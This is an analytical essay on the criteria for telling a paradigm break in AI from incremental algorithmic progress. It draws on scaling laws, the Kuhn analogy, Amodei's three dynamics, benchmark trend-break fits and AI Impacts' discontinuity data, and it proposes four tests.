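# Criteria for Telling a Paradigm Break in AI from Incremental Algorithmic Progress

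## What separates a paradigm break from ordinary algorithmic progress?

In artificial intelligence (AI), algorithmic progress is improvement in what a given amount of computation achieves. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A paradigm break is an advance after which the old relation between inputs and performance no longer describes progress, even after rescaling by a constant. The field has no agreed standard for telling the two apart. Since late 2024, people who build and study AI have disagreed about whether reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, count as a new paradigm.

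### Training, pretraining and inference

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust them during training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the future of AI, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Each year, better chips provided roughly 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, and companies spent roughly 2.5 times as much money.

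Pretraining long used most of that compute. In this stage, developers have the model predict each next piece of a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters to improve the predictions. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is whatever piece comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has had little training in working through a problem.

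Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes afterwards. The model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic check scores each attempt, using a known answer in mathematics or a program's tests in coding. Training then makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely. The method therefore needs problems whose solutions a machine can check. A reasoning model is a language model trained mainly with RLVR to write long chains of thought. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025.

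Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. Generating each word takes computation, so a model that writes ten pages of working uses far more than one that writes a sentence. An operator can also use more by sampling many attempts and choosing among them. Inference compute comes up in arguments about paradigms because using more of it gives a reasoning model better answers as well as longer ones.

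### Moving along a curve and shifting it

A scaling law is a fitted curve relating performance to an input such as compute. For pretraining the usual form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the model's prediction error on unseen text, C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A is a constant. The power α, the returns exponent, sets how fast the removable part of the error falls as compute grows.

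A made-up method has A = 1 and α = 0.1, with compute measured in units of one small training run. Its removable error is 0.79 at 10 units and 0.50 at 1,000 units. If a better training procedure made every operation as effective as two, the removable error would drop to 0.74 at 10 units and 0.47 at 1,000 units, which the old method would reach at 20 and 2,000 units. The compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method, is therefore 2 at both sizes.

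That is a curve shift, and anyone who knows the old curve can keep using it by doubling the compute figure. Forecasters do this on a large scale when they use "effective compute". Genewein and colleagues multiply the 1.5 for chips, the 2.5 for spending and a further 3 for better algorithms. They round the product down to tenfold growth a year.

If the scaling exponent changes, no single multiplier converts the old method into the new one. Anson Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, draws ordinary progress as a line shifting sideways and then discusses a new, steeper line. With the steeper line, the gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with the size of the training run.

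Gains that grow with scale may account for much of what looks like steady progress. An earlier estimate had algorithms making pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold at small compute scales. Ho reads their results as showing that most of the remainder came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. He is wary of relying too heavily on this, since they ran experiments only up to about 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23. Still, a smooth yearly rate of progress is poor evidence that every step behind it was small.

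### Kuhn's word in an engineering field

The term "paradigm" in this sense comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that most research is "normal science", in which a community shares theories, methods and model solutions, called exemplars, and works out the details. Anomalies accumulate, a crisis follows, and eventually the community moves to a new framework. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of crowdsourcing research, notes that Kuhn thought sociological factors played a part in this process, along with evidence.

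*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) applied the scheme to AI and counted four paradigms. Expert systems ran on rules people wrote by hand, and progress stalled because getting reliable rules out of experts could take years. Machine learning drew the rules from data, but people first had to describe the data in terms the machine could use, such as "inflammation" in a medical scan. Deep learning, which stacks many layers of artificial neurons, learned those descriptions from raw images, sound and text. Pretrained models such as GPT-3 removed much of the need to build a separate system for every task.

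In Dhar's account, a bottleneck plays the role of Kuhn's crisis. The bottleneck is usually somebody's slow and expensive labour, and each new paradigm begins with the method that relieves it. This part of the analogy works well.

Other parts of Kuhn's account do not fit AI. Dhar cites the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who called AI a "science of the artificial" because it designs things to meet a goal, whereas natural science describes the world as it exists. Observations can refute a theory of planetary motion, but a language model is replaced, without being refuted, when another does the job better or more cheaply. *Programming Paradigms, Turing Completeness and Computational Thinking* (2020) raises a related difficulty in a neighbouring field. A new paradigm in Kuhn's sense explains things its predecessor could not, and by that standard the rival styles of programming are not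 distinct paradigms.

Dhar's summary table uses a plus sign to mark each new source of knowledge as an addition to the earlier ones. His paradigms therefore accumulate, which fits poorly with Kuhn's account, where a new paradigm displaces the old one. His last two paradigms also share an exemplar, the deep neural network, and only the word "pre-trained" separates them. If exemplars define a paradigm, it is doubtful that the final shift is a paradigm break. Dhar's case for it rests on how widely people can use the resulting systems.

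Kuhn's revolutions also leave the two camps without shared rules of debate. The old paradigm supplied those rules, as *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) explains, so neither camp has reason to accept the other's case. AI researchers do have shared rules in their benchmarks, which are public sets of test problems for comparing rival methods. Kuhn also expected established practitioners to resist a new paradigm, but *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* describes computer vision researchers eagerly adopting deep learning. An engineering field needs a simpler criterion, based on what it achieves with its inputs.

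### Amodei's three dynamics

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offered a criterion for telling a paradigm break from ordinary algorithmic progress. He distinguished three dynamics.

The first is movement along a scaling law. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. The second is "shifting the curve". An idea that doubles the value of compute cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and the 60% model to $50 million. He said frontier companies regularly find such improvements, which often multiply the value of compute by about 1.2, sometimes by about 2, and very occasionally by about 10. He guessed that together they multiply it by about four each year, and observed that companies put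 the savings into better models.

The third is "shifting the paradigm", where "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit" or developers add a new type of scaling to training. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning that teaches a model to produce chains of thought, which Amodei classed as a new paradigm. He thought it was important because it was still at an early stage. Companies were spending so little on this second stage of training that raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and they were already working to raise it to hundreds of millions and beyond.

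Amodei used the scheme to sort two DeepSeek models released about a month apart. DeepSeek-V3 was a pretrained model whose reported training cost of $6 million had startled many observers. Amodei argued that costs were already falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was perhaps a factor of two behind the best American models, so a cost eight times lower would have been on trend. R1 added the reinforcement learning stage to V3. It belonged to the new paradigm, but he thought it was much less interesting than V3 as engineering because it essentially replicated what OpenAI had done with o1. The essay defended American export controls on chips, and an unremarkable V3 suited that argument, but the classification doesn't depend on that argument.

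Amodei's criterion doesn't depend on the size of the gain. A tenfold multiplier is still a curve shift, while a second stage of training counts as a new paradigm even if it costs almost nothing, because it gives developers something new to spend on. The criterion's main advantage is that it can be checked. Its weakness is that the phrase "a bit" is vague. Companies change what they scale all the time, with new data mixtures or longer documents, and Amodei gives no threshold for when a change stops being routine.

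### A higher bar: new architectures and optimisers

Genewein and colleagues reserve the term for much rarer events. They describe the current paradigm as pretraining large transformers (the neural network design behind most of today's language models), followed by several rounds of further training and then test-time scaling. Test-time scaling is their name for using extra inference compute on chains of thought or search. A paradigm shift would be more dramatic, "such as completely novel architectures or optimization procedures". Their candidates include brain-like chips running networks of spiking neurons, analogue computing, and pretraining by reinforcement learning. They use "evolution of the current paradigm" for anything that a large research community already pursues with frontier-scale models, and they discuss test-time scaling under that heading.

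They consider test-time scaling significant. They write that it shows capabilities can expand "orthogonally to model scale (to some degree)", so a developer can improve results without building a larger model. Amodei would presumably call that a new type of scaling.

The bar is high because the purpose is forecasting. Of the routes to more powerful AI that the report considers, only the continued scaling of compute, models and data has a historical record to which a forecaster can fit a curve. Real paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict, according to the report, so it makes sense to reserve the label for changes that nobody can foresee.

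The boundary is hard to apply in practice, though. It depends partly on how many people are working on an idea, so the same idea could start as a paradigm shift and become an evolution once it caught on. Elsewhere, the report describes paradigm shifts as approaches that "significantly evolve or even sharply deviate from" current practice, which would include the evolutions too. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to classify, because it would be a shift if it replaced ordinary pretraining but is an evolution when applied afterwards. Over the past year, according to the report, the later stages of training, often built on reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute. The report gives no proportion at which the evolution would become a shift.

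### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Published rates of algorithmic progress for large language models (LLMs) cluster around a halving of the required compute every six to eight months. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes (2026), a writer on AI safety, argued that these figures combine very different things, and he sorted the progress into five kinds.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of its size |
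|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, training procedure | The switch to transformers, then probably less than 10× from 2018 to 2026 |
| Longer context | Techniques that let a model handle long documents within its memory | Very important, no figure |
| Optimisations for a particular setup | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 3× to 20× on fixed hardware, with a ceiling |
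| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text, training small models on the output of large ones | Important, no general figure |
| Changes "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'" | Reinforcement learning from human feedback or verifiable rewards, image input, tools | None |

Byrnes tried the scheme on a small case. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, and a recent project called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggested a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from data, which multiply to 600. The split is guesswork, and he admits to having no experience of training language models. It still fairly illustrates ordinary progress, in which people do an existing task for less money and the savings multiply, but it includes no factor for reasoning training.

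One reader objected that the effect of reasoning training can be measured. A small model that has had it can match a much larger base model on a benchmark, and the reader counted the difference in compute as an efficiency gain like any other. Byrnes answered that he was assessing two particular published rates. Epoch AI's rate used prediction error on text, which reasoning training isn't meant to lower, and Amodei's fourfold figure did not seem, from its wording, to include reasoning training. The reader replied that this was a reason to stop using prediction error. The reader also conceded that reinforcement learning had opened up new training data, namely problems with automatic checks, so progress in algorithms could no longer be cleanly separated from progress in data.

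The objection holds wherever a base model could reach the same score with a realistic amount of compute. Where it could not, calculating the compute-equivalent gain requires extrapolating the old curve beyond the range anyone has tested, so the result means little. The exchange did not settle how many tasks are of this second kind, which has to be determined by experiment.

In a passing remark, Byrnes describes paradigm shifts as attempts to do something different rather than do the same thing more efficiently. He expects one after language models, and he doesn't apply the term to reasoning training.

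### One advance, several classifications

Other observers classify the same advance differently. In its essay, Epoch AI lists the first reasoning models alongside the adoption of the transformer simply as examples of software progress, its term for algorithmic progress plus better data. It also acknowledges that no existing estimate fully captures improvements made after pretraining, because companies publish too little about their spending on that stage.

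MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes training after pretraining and estimates algorithmic progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, compared with about threefold in the standard estimate for pretraining alone. The wider definition can explain only part of the gap, because the two estimates also cover different years and use different methods.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines the current paradigm most broadly, as anything that builds on more compute and data, on learning and search, and on algorithms that use these more efficiently. This includes both GPT-3 and AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from 2016, and puts chatbots and reasoning models "on the same spectrum". Such a broad definition suits the paper's safety plan for systems that developers might build soon. But the definition would be of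 little use for detecting a paradigm break, since hardly anything since 2012 falls outside it.

None of these writers disputes that developers took a pretrained model, trained it further on problems with checkable answers, and got much better results in mathematics and coding. Amodei sees a new paradigm because developers have something new to scale. Genewein and colleagues see an evolution because the network and the optimiser are familiar. Epoch AI sees software progress because the same capability now takes less training compute. Byrnes sees progress that an efficiency figure cannot express. The first three descriptions could all be true, but Byrnes and Epoch AI conflict because Byrnes denies that Epoch AI's unit of measurement applies.

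The distinction matters to forecasters because many of them estimate how much training compute a capability needs and when a developer will be able to afford it. They can account for a curve shift by changing one multiplier in that calculation, but after a paradigm break the curve they based it on no longer applies.

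## Is a large or sudden jump enough to show a break?

A big gain is the most intuitive sign of a paradigm break. Its size can be measured by how much compute it replaces, how many years it would have taken at the earlier pace of progress, or how much it lastingly changes that pace. Reasoning models score differently on each measure.

### How much compute was o1 worth?

In an August 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. They compared OpenAI's o1, the full version of o1-preview, with GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI chat model that they considered o1's likely predecessor.

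They fitted a sigmoid to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. This S-shaped curve rises with compute and flattens near the top of the scale. They then found the compute at which the curve matched o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's actual compute to get the gain.

At this step, a small error in a high score can change the estimate a great deal, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer. A base model that gets 50% of the questions right has odds of 1 to 1. If its reasoning version gets 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 and the compute-equivalent gain is 10. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gain is 100, so 15 more points multiply the estimate by ten.

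On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, Ho and Berg found a gain of about 9. They repeated the exercise on two sets of competition mathematics problems, with other pairs of OpenAI models, and with Anthropic's Claude models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. The gains were broadly between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. They wrote that this was plausibly more than the transformer had contributed on these benchmarks. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

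Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also useful because users can run it with or without extended thinking. Ho and Berg divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it, and concluded that training and longer thinking had contributed about equally. For a tenfold gain, an even split means a factor of roughly 3 from each. The gain from longer thinking required more inference compute, because the model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens (pieces of text).

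The gain also varied with the task. Reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, including GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. On most of the others, they gained more than five percentage points. Ho and Berg warned that benchmarks favour short questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best.

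They called the estimates highly uncertain because there were few data points, some test questions may have leaked into training data, and outsiders can only guess which base model each reasoning model was built on. The method also ignores other improvements in pretraining. Newer GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so attributing all their gains to compute makes the fitted curve too steep. The curve then understates how much extra compute a given rise in score would require, so the estimated gain from reasoning is too low.

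Even if the true figure is 10, it is no larger than the rare tenfold gains that Amodei counts as curve shifts. That much extra compute would also have been attainable. The data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include rough estimates of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for training GPT-4o and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. By these estimates, xAI used more than ten times GPT-4o's compute within a year of o1's release, though part of Grok 4's total went on reinforcement learning. A hundred times GPT-4o's compute would have been far more than Grok 4's total, and Ho and Berg note that for very large gains the equivalent pretraining run is only hypothetical, because there isn't enough text for it.

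The more serious problem is that each estimate starts from a base model of one size. For GPT-4o, a curve shift and a scale-dependent gain could both produce an estimate of 10. Telling them apart would require repeating the measurement on a much smaller and a much larger base model with comparable reasoning training, and Ho and Berg had no such data.

### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses time as the unit instead. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI may develop, and it wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends. For each new data point, its researchers calculated how early the advance had arrived:

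jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

In the group's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new version now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. They called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

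AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty contained at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. Grace (2020) recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress. The group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its figures give at most an upper limit on how common jumps are.

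Neither of the two AI trends in the collection contained a jump of ten years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest that AlexNet, a deep neural network, won in 2012. AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to extrapolate from, which is a weak basis for judging whether a result came early or late.

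The same calculation is possible for o1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. In data that Epoch AI took from the index in September 2026, the best scores of non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. That trend line was at 134.3 in mid-December 2024, and o1 scored 142.7, a gap equal to a little over a year of progress at the old rate. If the old rate is instead calculated from only the record-setting models up to June 2024, it is about 3 points a year. At that rate, the whole rise from the June record to o1 equals nearly four years of progress.

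Either way, o1 falls well short of a "moderate" discontinuity, but this is partly because the threshold is so high. At 6 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 60 points, while the best score on the index rose by only 36 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A field that moves this fast could go through several paradigm breaks without producing a ten-year jump.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve the analyst extrapolates. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the sizes of British warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, which climbs towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

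### Fitting a change of trend

A lasting change of pace looks like better evidence than a single jump, because a one-off gain leaves the slope of later progress unchanged. The usual way to look for one is to fit a line with a hinge in it:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date and τ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before τ, so progress runs at b points a year before the breakpoint and b + c points a year after it, and the two lines meet at τ. The analyst fits a, b and c for many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. Because a hinged line has two more adjustable numbers than a straight one, it always fits at least as well. Analysts therefore compare the two with a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra adjustable numbers.

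In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI applied this to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record on the index. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. The hinged line had a better BIC than the straight one in about 80% of resampled datasets. Epoch AI didn't compare it with a smooth exponential curve, which also speeds up but has no breakpoint.

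The date makes it hard to credit reasoning models with the change. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the breakpoint and after the end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for it, which runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

Part of this discrepancy may come from the method. A hinged line has to be continuous, so when a trend jumps suddenly and then climbs more steeply, the line can only approximate the jump by bending early. The trend lines Epoch AI published in September 2026 give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, about 4.7 points above the line for other models, and rises nearly 8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it meets the lower line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. A breakpoint in April is therefore compatible with a change that happened in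 September.

The same data are also compatible with an earlier change. The best non-reasoning score rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in less than eleven months. The early scores are imprecise (the 90% interval for GPT-4 spans about nine points), so the contrast may be exaggerated. Still, progress among models without long chains of thought seems to have sped up too, and o1 cannot explain the part of that speedup that came before its release.

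### Task lengths and their limits

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's task horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with 50% success. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted a line with one bend to the logarithm of these horizons. The date of the bend was uncertain, as a reader had suspected. When the analysis left out some of the data points at random, the median estimate fell in spring 2024, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. Epoch AI's fit to METR's horizons put an acceleration of 40% in October 2024, just after the release of o1-preview. The two analyses used much the same data but placed the change on opposite sides of the release that might explain it.

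The post then fit separate lines to the models with and without chains of thought. Its author took the result as good evidence that chains of thought were responsible, but allowed that companies may have put much more compute into RLVR at the same time. One commenter suggested that RLVR came before chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 without long chains of thought, was unusually good at software engineering, and some people suspected that reinforcement learning was the reason.

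METR's measurements are rough. Its estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, is 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. The website Globaia notes that METR considers horizons above 16 hours less reliable, and by April 2026 the longest estimate was already about 17 hours. The series is therefore least informative for the newest models, where a further change of pace would appear.

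*METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, puts current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. If that is right, the trend is steep partly because companies can quickly raise spending on reinforcement learning, which started from a very small base. A trend fitted to such a period would be a poor guide to the returns once the spending has caught up.

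### Jump and slope together

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided the hinge problem by comparing several kinds of curve on four measures: the capabilities index, METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working machine learning code. The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, including a straight line, a hinged line, an exponential, and two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. They fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process.

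Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, and the two unconnected lines predicted best there. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The report suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such a constrained test, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

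This is the best statistical evidence that something changed in late 2024, but it doesn't show the cause. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and according to the report, heavier reinforcement learning, greater use of inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. Epoch AI updated the analysis with data to September 2026 and found gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. But it classed every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. There are no other models to compare them with after that date, so the rate for reasoning models also includes the effect of anything else that improved.

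The apparent size of a jump also depends on the units. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the gaps between scores on Epoch AI's index depend on modelling assumptions, much as the gaps between IQ scores do. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150, so stretching or compressing the top of the scale can create or remove a bend in the trend. The post adds that the index and METR's horizons might both show an acceleration in 2024 because of a shared measurement flaw, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Rescaling wouldn't change the ranking of models released at the same time, however, and in December 2024 o1 outscored every non-reasoning model on the index.

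### Big jumps without a break, and breaks that start small

The *Great Eastern* was one of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' collection, but it led to little. The ship ran at a loss for years, its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Its designer had made an existing kind of ship much larger than anyone needed.

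Claude Mythos Preview may be a milder case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the model scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, according to figures quoted in a discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That trend rose 13.6 points a year, so the lead was about five months. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts the lead at around seven months. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the earlier trend. That alone is weak evidence that the jump didn't last, since a company can develop a stronger and a weaker model at the same time. But Claude Fable 5, which set the record on Epoch AI's public index that June, was also within about half a point of the trend line for reasoning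 models, although Epoch AI included it when fitting that line. So far the jump doesn't seem to have started a new trend.

The pace of progress has also changed without a comparable jump. In AI Impacts' data, the first jet-propelled car arrived just before land speed records went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164, yet none of the new records was ten years ahead of the trend across all records. High-temperature superconductors also began without a large jump. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, and in 1986 researchers found one made of an unexpected ceramic material. Its temperature limit was not far above the trend, so Grace considers the discovery surprising mainly for theoretical reasons. The 140-year jump came a year later, from a related compound.

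Aircraft show that a break can begin years before it appears in the obvious statistic, in this case the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of record-breaking liners in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. It could fly only a few hundred feet, so it didn't appear in the transatlantic record. Over the next sixteen years aircraft gained speed much faster than ships did, so the record jumped in 1919, when the first aircraft with the range to cross without stopping was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

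Jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to occur together. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a large jump is a good reason to look for a new trend, but it is far from proof of one, because in six of the 20 trends with jumps, no sharp change in rate coincided with a jump.

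As Amodei noted, companies at first spent very little on reasoning training. Returns could continue as that spending grows, or they could run out early, and a tenfold gain from the first models is compatible with either outcome. To find out which happens, researchers have to increase the spending step by step and measure performance at each step.

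## What would each of the four tests require?

To test for a paradigm break, an analyst has to compare how inputs turned into performance before and after an advance. Four kinds of change would make the old relationship between them unusable: developers gain a new input worth scaling, error falls at a different rate as compute grows, models learn from information that the old method could not use, or a different input becomes the scarce one, meaning the one where a little more spending would improve performance most.

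No published standard combines these four tests. The axis test makes Amodei's criterion of a new type of scaling more precise. The exponent test builds on the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The signal and scarcity tests extend Dhar's account, in which each new source of knowledge relieves a bottleneck. The numerical thresholds are conventions that don't come from any source, and they are strict enough that a real advance could fail them.

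| Test | An advance passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| New scaling axis | An input that used to bring little return now brings steady gains over at least a hundredfold increase, on several kinds of task, and more of the old input could not match them at a feasible cost | The gains fade early, appear on one kind of task only, or are within the old method's reach |
| Different returns exponent | The compute-equivalent gain keeps growing with compute when both methods are well tuned at every size | The gain stays the same, within measurement error, over at least a thousandfold range of compute |
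| New training signal | The model improves as developers add information that the old method could not use | The improvement survives without that information, or comes from choosing better among the same data |
| Changed scarce input | The next dollar now does most good when spent on a different input, and budgets move towards it | The old input still brings the most per dollar, or only prices have changed |

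### The axis test

A hypothetical model can search a library of documents before it answers. At first it searches badly, and enlarging the library from 1,000 to 100,000 documents raises its score from 40% to 41%. Its developer then finds a way to teach it to search better. Now it scores 42% with 1,000 documents, 50% with 10,000 and 58% with 100,000, and its scores rise similarly on medical, legal and engineering questions.

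The developer also has to check whether more of the old input, training compute, could have produced the same gain. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 4 points. Matching the 16 points gained from the larger library would then take 10,000 times as much compute. If the present model cost $50 million to train, that would cost $500 billion, so the library counts as a new axis. If ten times as much compute had added 16 points, the developer could have matched the library for $500 million. The library would then be a curve shift, because the old method could have achieved the same gain at a higher cost.

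A new method passes most clearly when the old one levels off completely. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-equivalent gain may then be undefined, since no amount of compute would let the old method catch up. Otherwise, the result depends on how much compute is feasible, which changes over time. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, they will be 10,000 times as large in under seven years. Anyone applying the test should therefore specify a budget and a date.

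False positives are likely when spending starts close to zero. A hundredfold increase from $1,000 to $100,000 shows little about what happens at $100 million, so the range should reach sums that matter in a developer's budget. False negatives are likely in the first months after an advance, when nobody has yet raised the new input a hundredfold. Requiring several kinds of task can also produce false negatives, because an input that transformed only chess programs would fail.

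### The exponent test

Take an old method whose removable error is a × C^(−α) and a new one whose removable error is a′ × C^(−α′), both above the same floor. A developer trains a model with the old method, using compute C. The new method reaches the same error with a different amount, C′, so

a′ × C′^(−α′) = a × C^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a′/a)^(1/α′) × C^(α/α′)

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

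C/C′ = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is C^0 = 1, so the gain is the same at every size. If they differ, the gain depends on C.

With α = 0.08 and α′ = 0.10, the power on C is 0.2, so the gain grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, for each tenfold rise in the old method's compute. If the two methods tie at one unit of compute, the gain is about 1.6 at 10 units, 4 at 1,000 and 10 at 100,000. At a tenth of a unit it is about 0.63, so the new method is worse. Measured against the new method's compute, the same gain grows by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold rise.

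A method would fail this test if, for example, experiments at four sizes, each ten times the last, gave gains of 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, which is a curve shift worth a factor of 3. With the exponents above and a starting gain of 3, the gains would instead be about 3, 4.8, 7.5 and 12.

The two cases are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of sizes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm that provides a 2-fold gain at 10^15 operations and a 1,000-fold gain at 10^25. If the gain grew evenly, it would multiply by about 1.9 with each tenfold increase in operations. A researcher who could test only at 10^15 and 10^16 operations would see gains of 2 and 3.7, and with noisy data might mistake them for the same modest improvement.

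Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, draws a related distinction that sorts some advances differently. He calls an advance compute-dependent if its benefits appear only with a lot of compute, and compute-independent if they appear at small scales and then "continue or accelerate". An accelerating gain would pass the exponent test, yet Josephson counts it as compute-independent. Multi-query attention, one of his compute-dependent examples, would fail the test because it doesn't change the relation between training compute and error. He estimates its compute-equivalent gain in training at 1, meaning none. It is still valuable because it reduces the memory a language model needs, which mattered little for the small models on which researchers first tried it in 2019 but a great deal for later ones.

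A badly run old method can produce a false positive. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. For each tenfold rise in compute, it recommended a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that both should grow about 3.2 times. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula that puts the gain from switching rules at a factor of about 2.6 at 10^16 operations, almost exactly 1 at 10^19, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7 at 10^23.

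The calculation assumes the same network and the same kind of data throughout, and changes only how compute is divided. The old rule for dividing it was close to ideal in the range where its inventors had tested it but got worse outside that range, so someone who compared only the two largest sizes would wrongly conclude that the exponent had changed. Requiring good tuning at every size removes this false positive, because the old network has the same exponent as the new one when its compute is divided properly.

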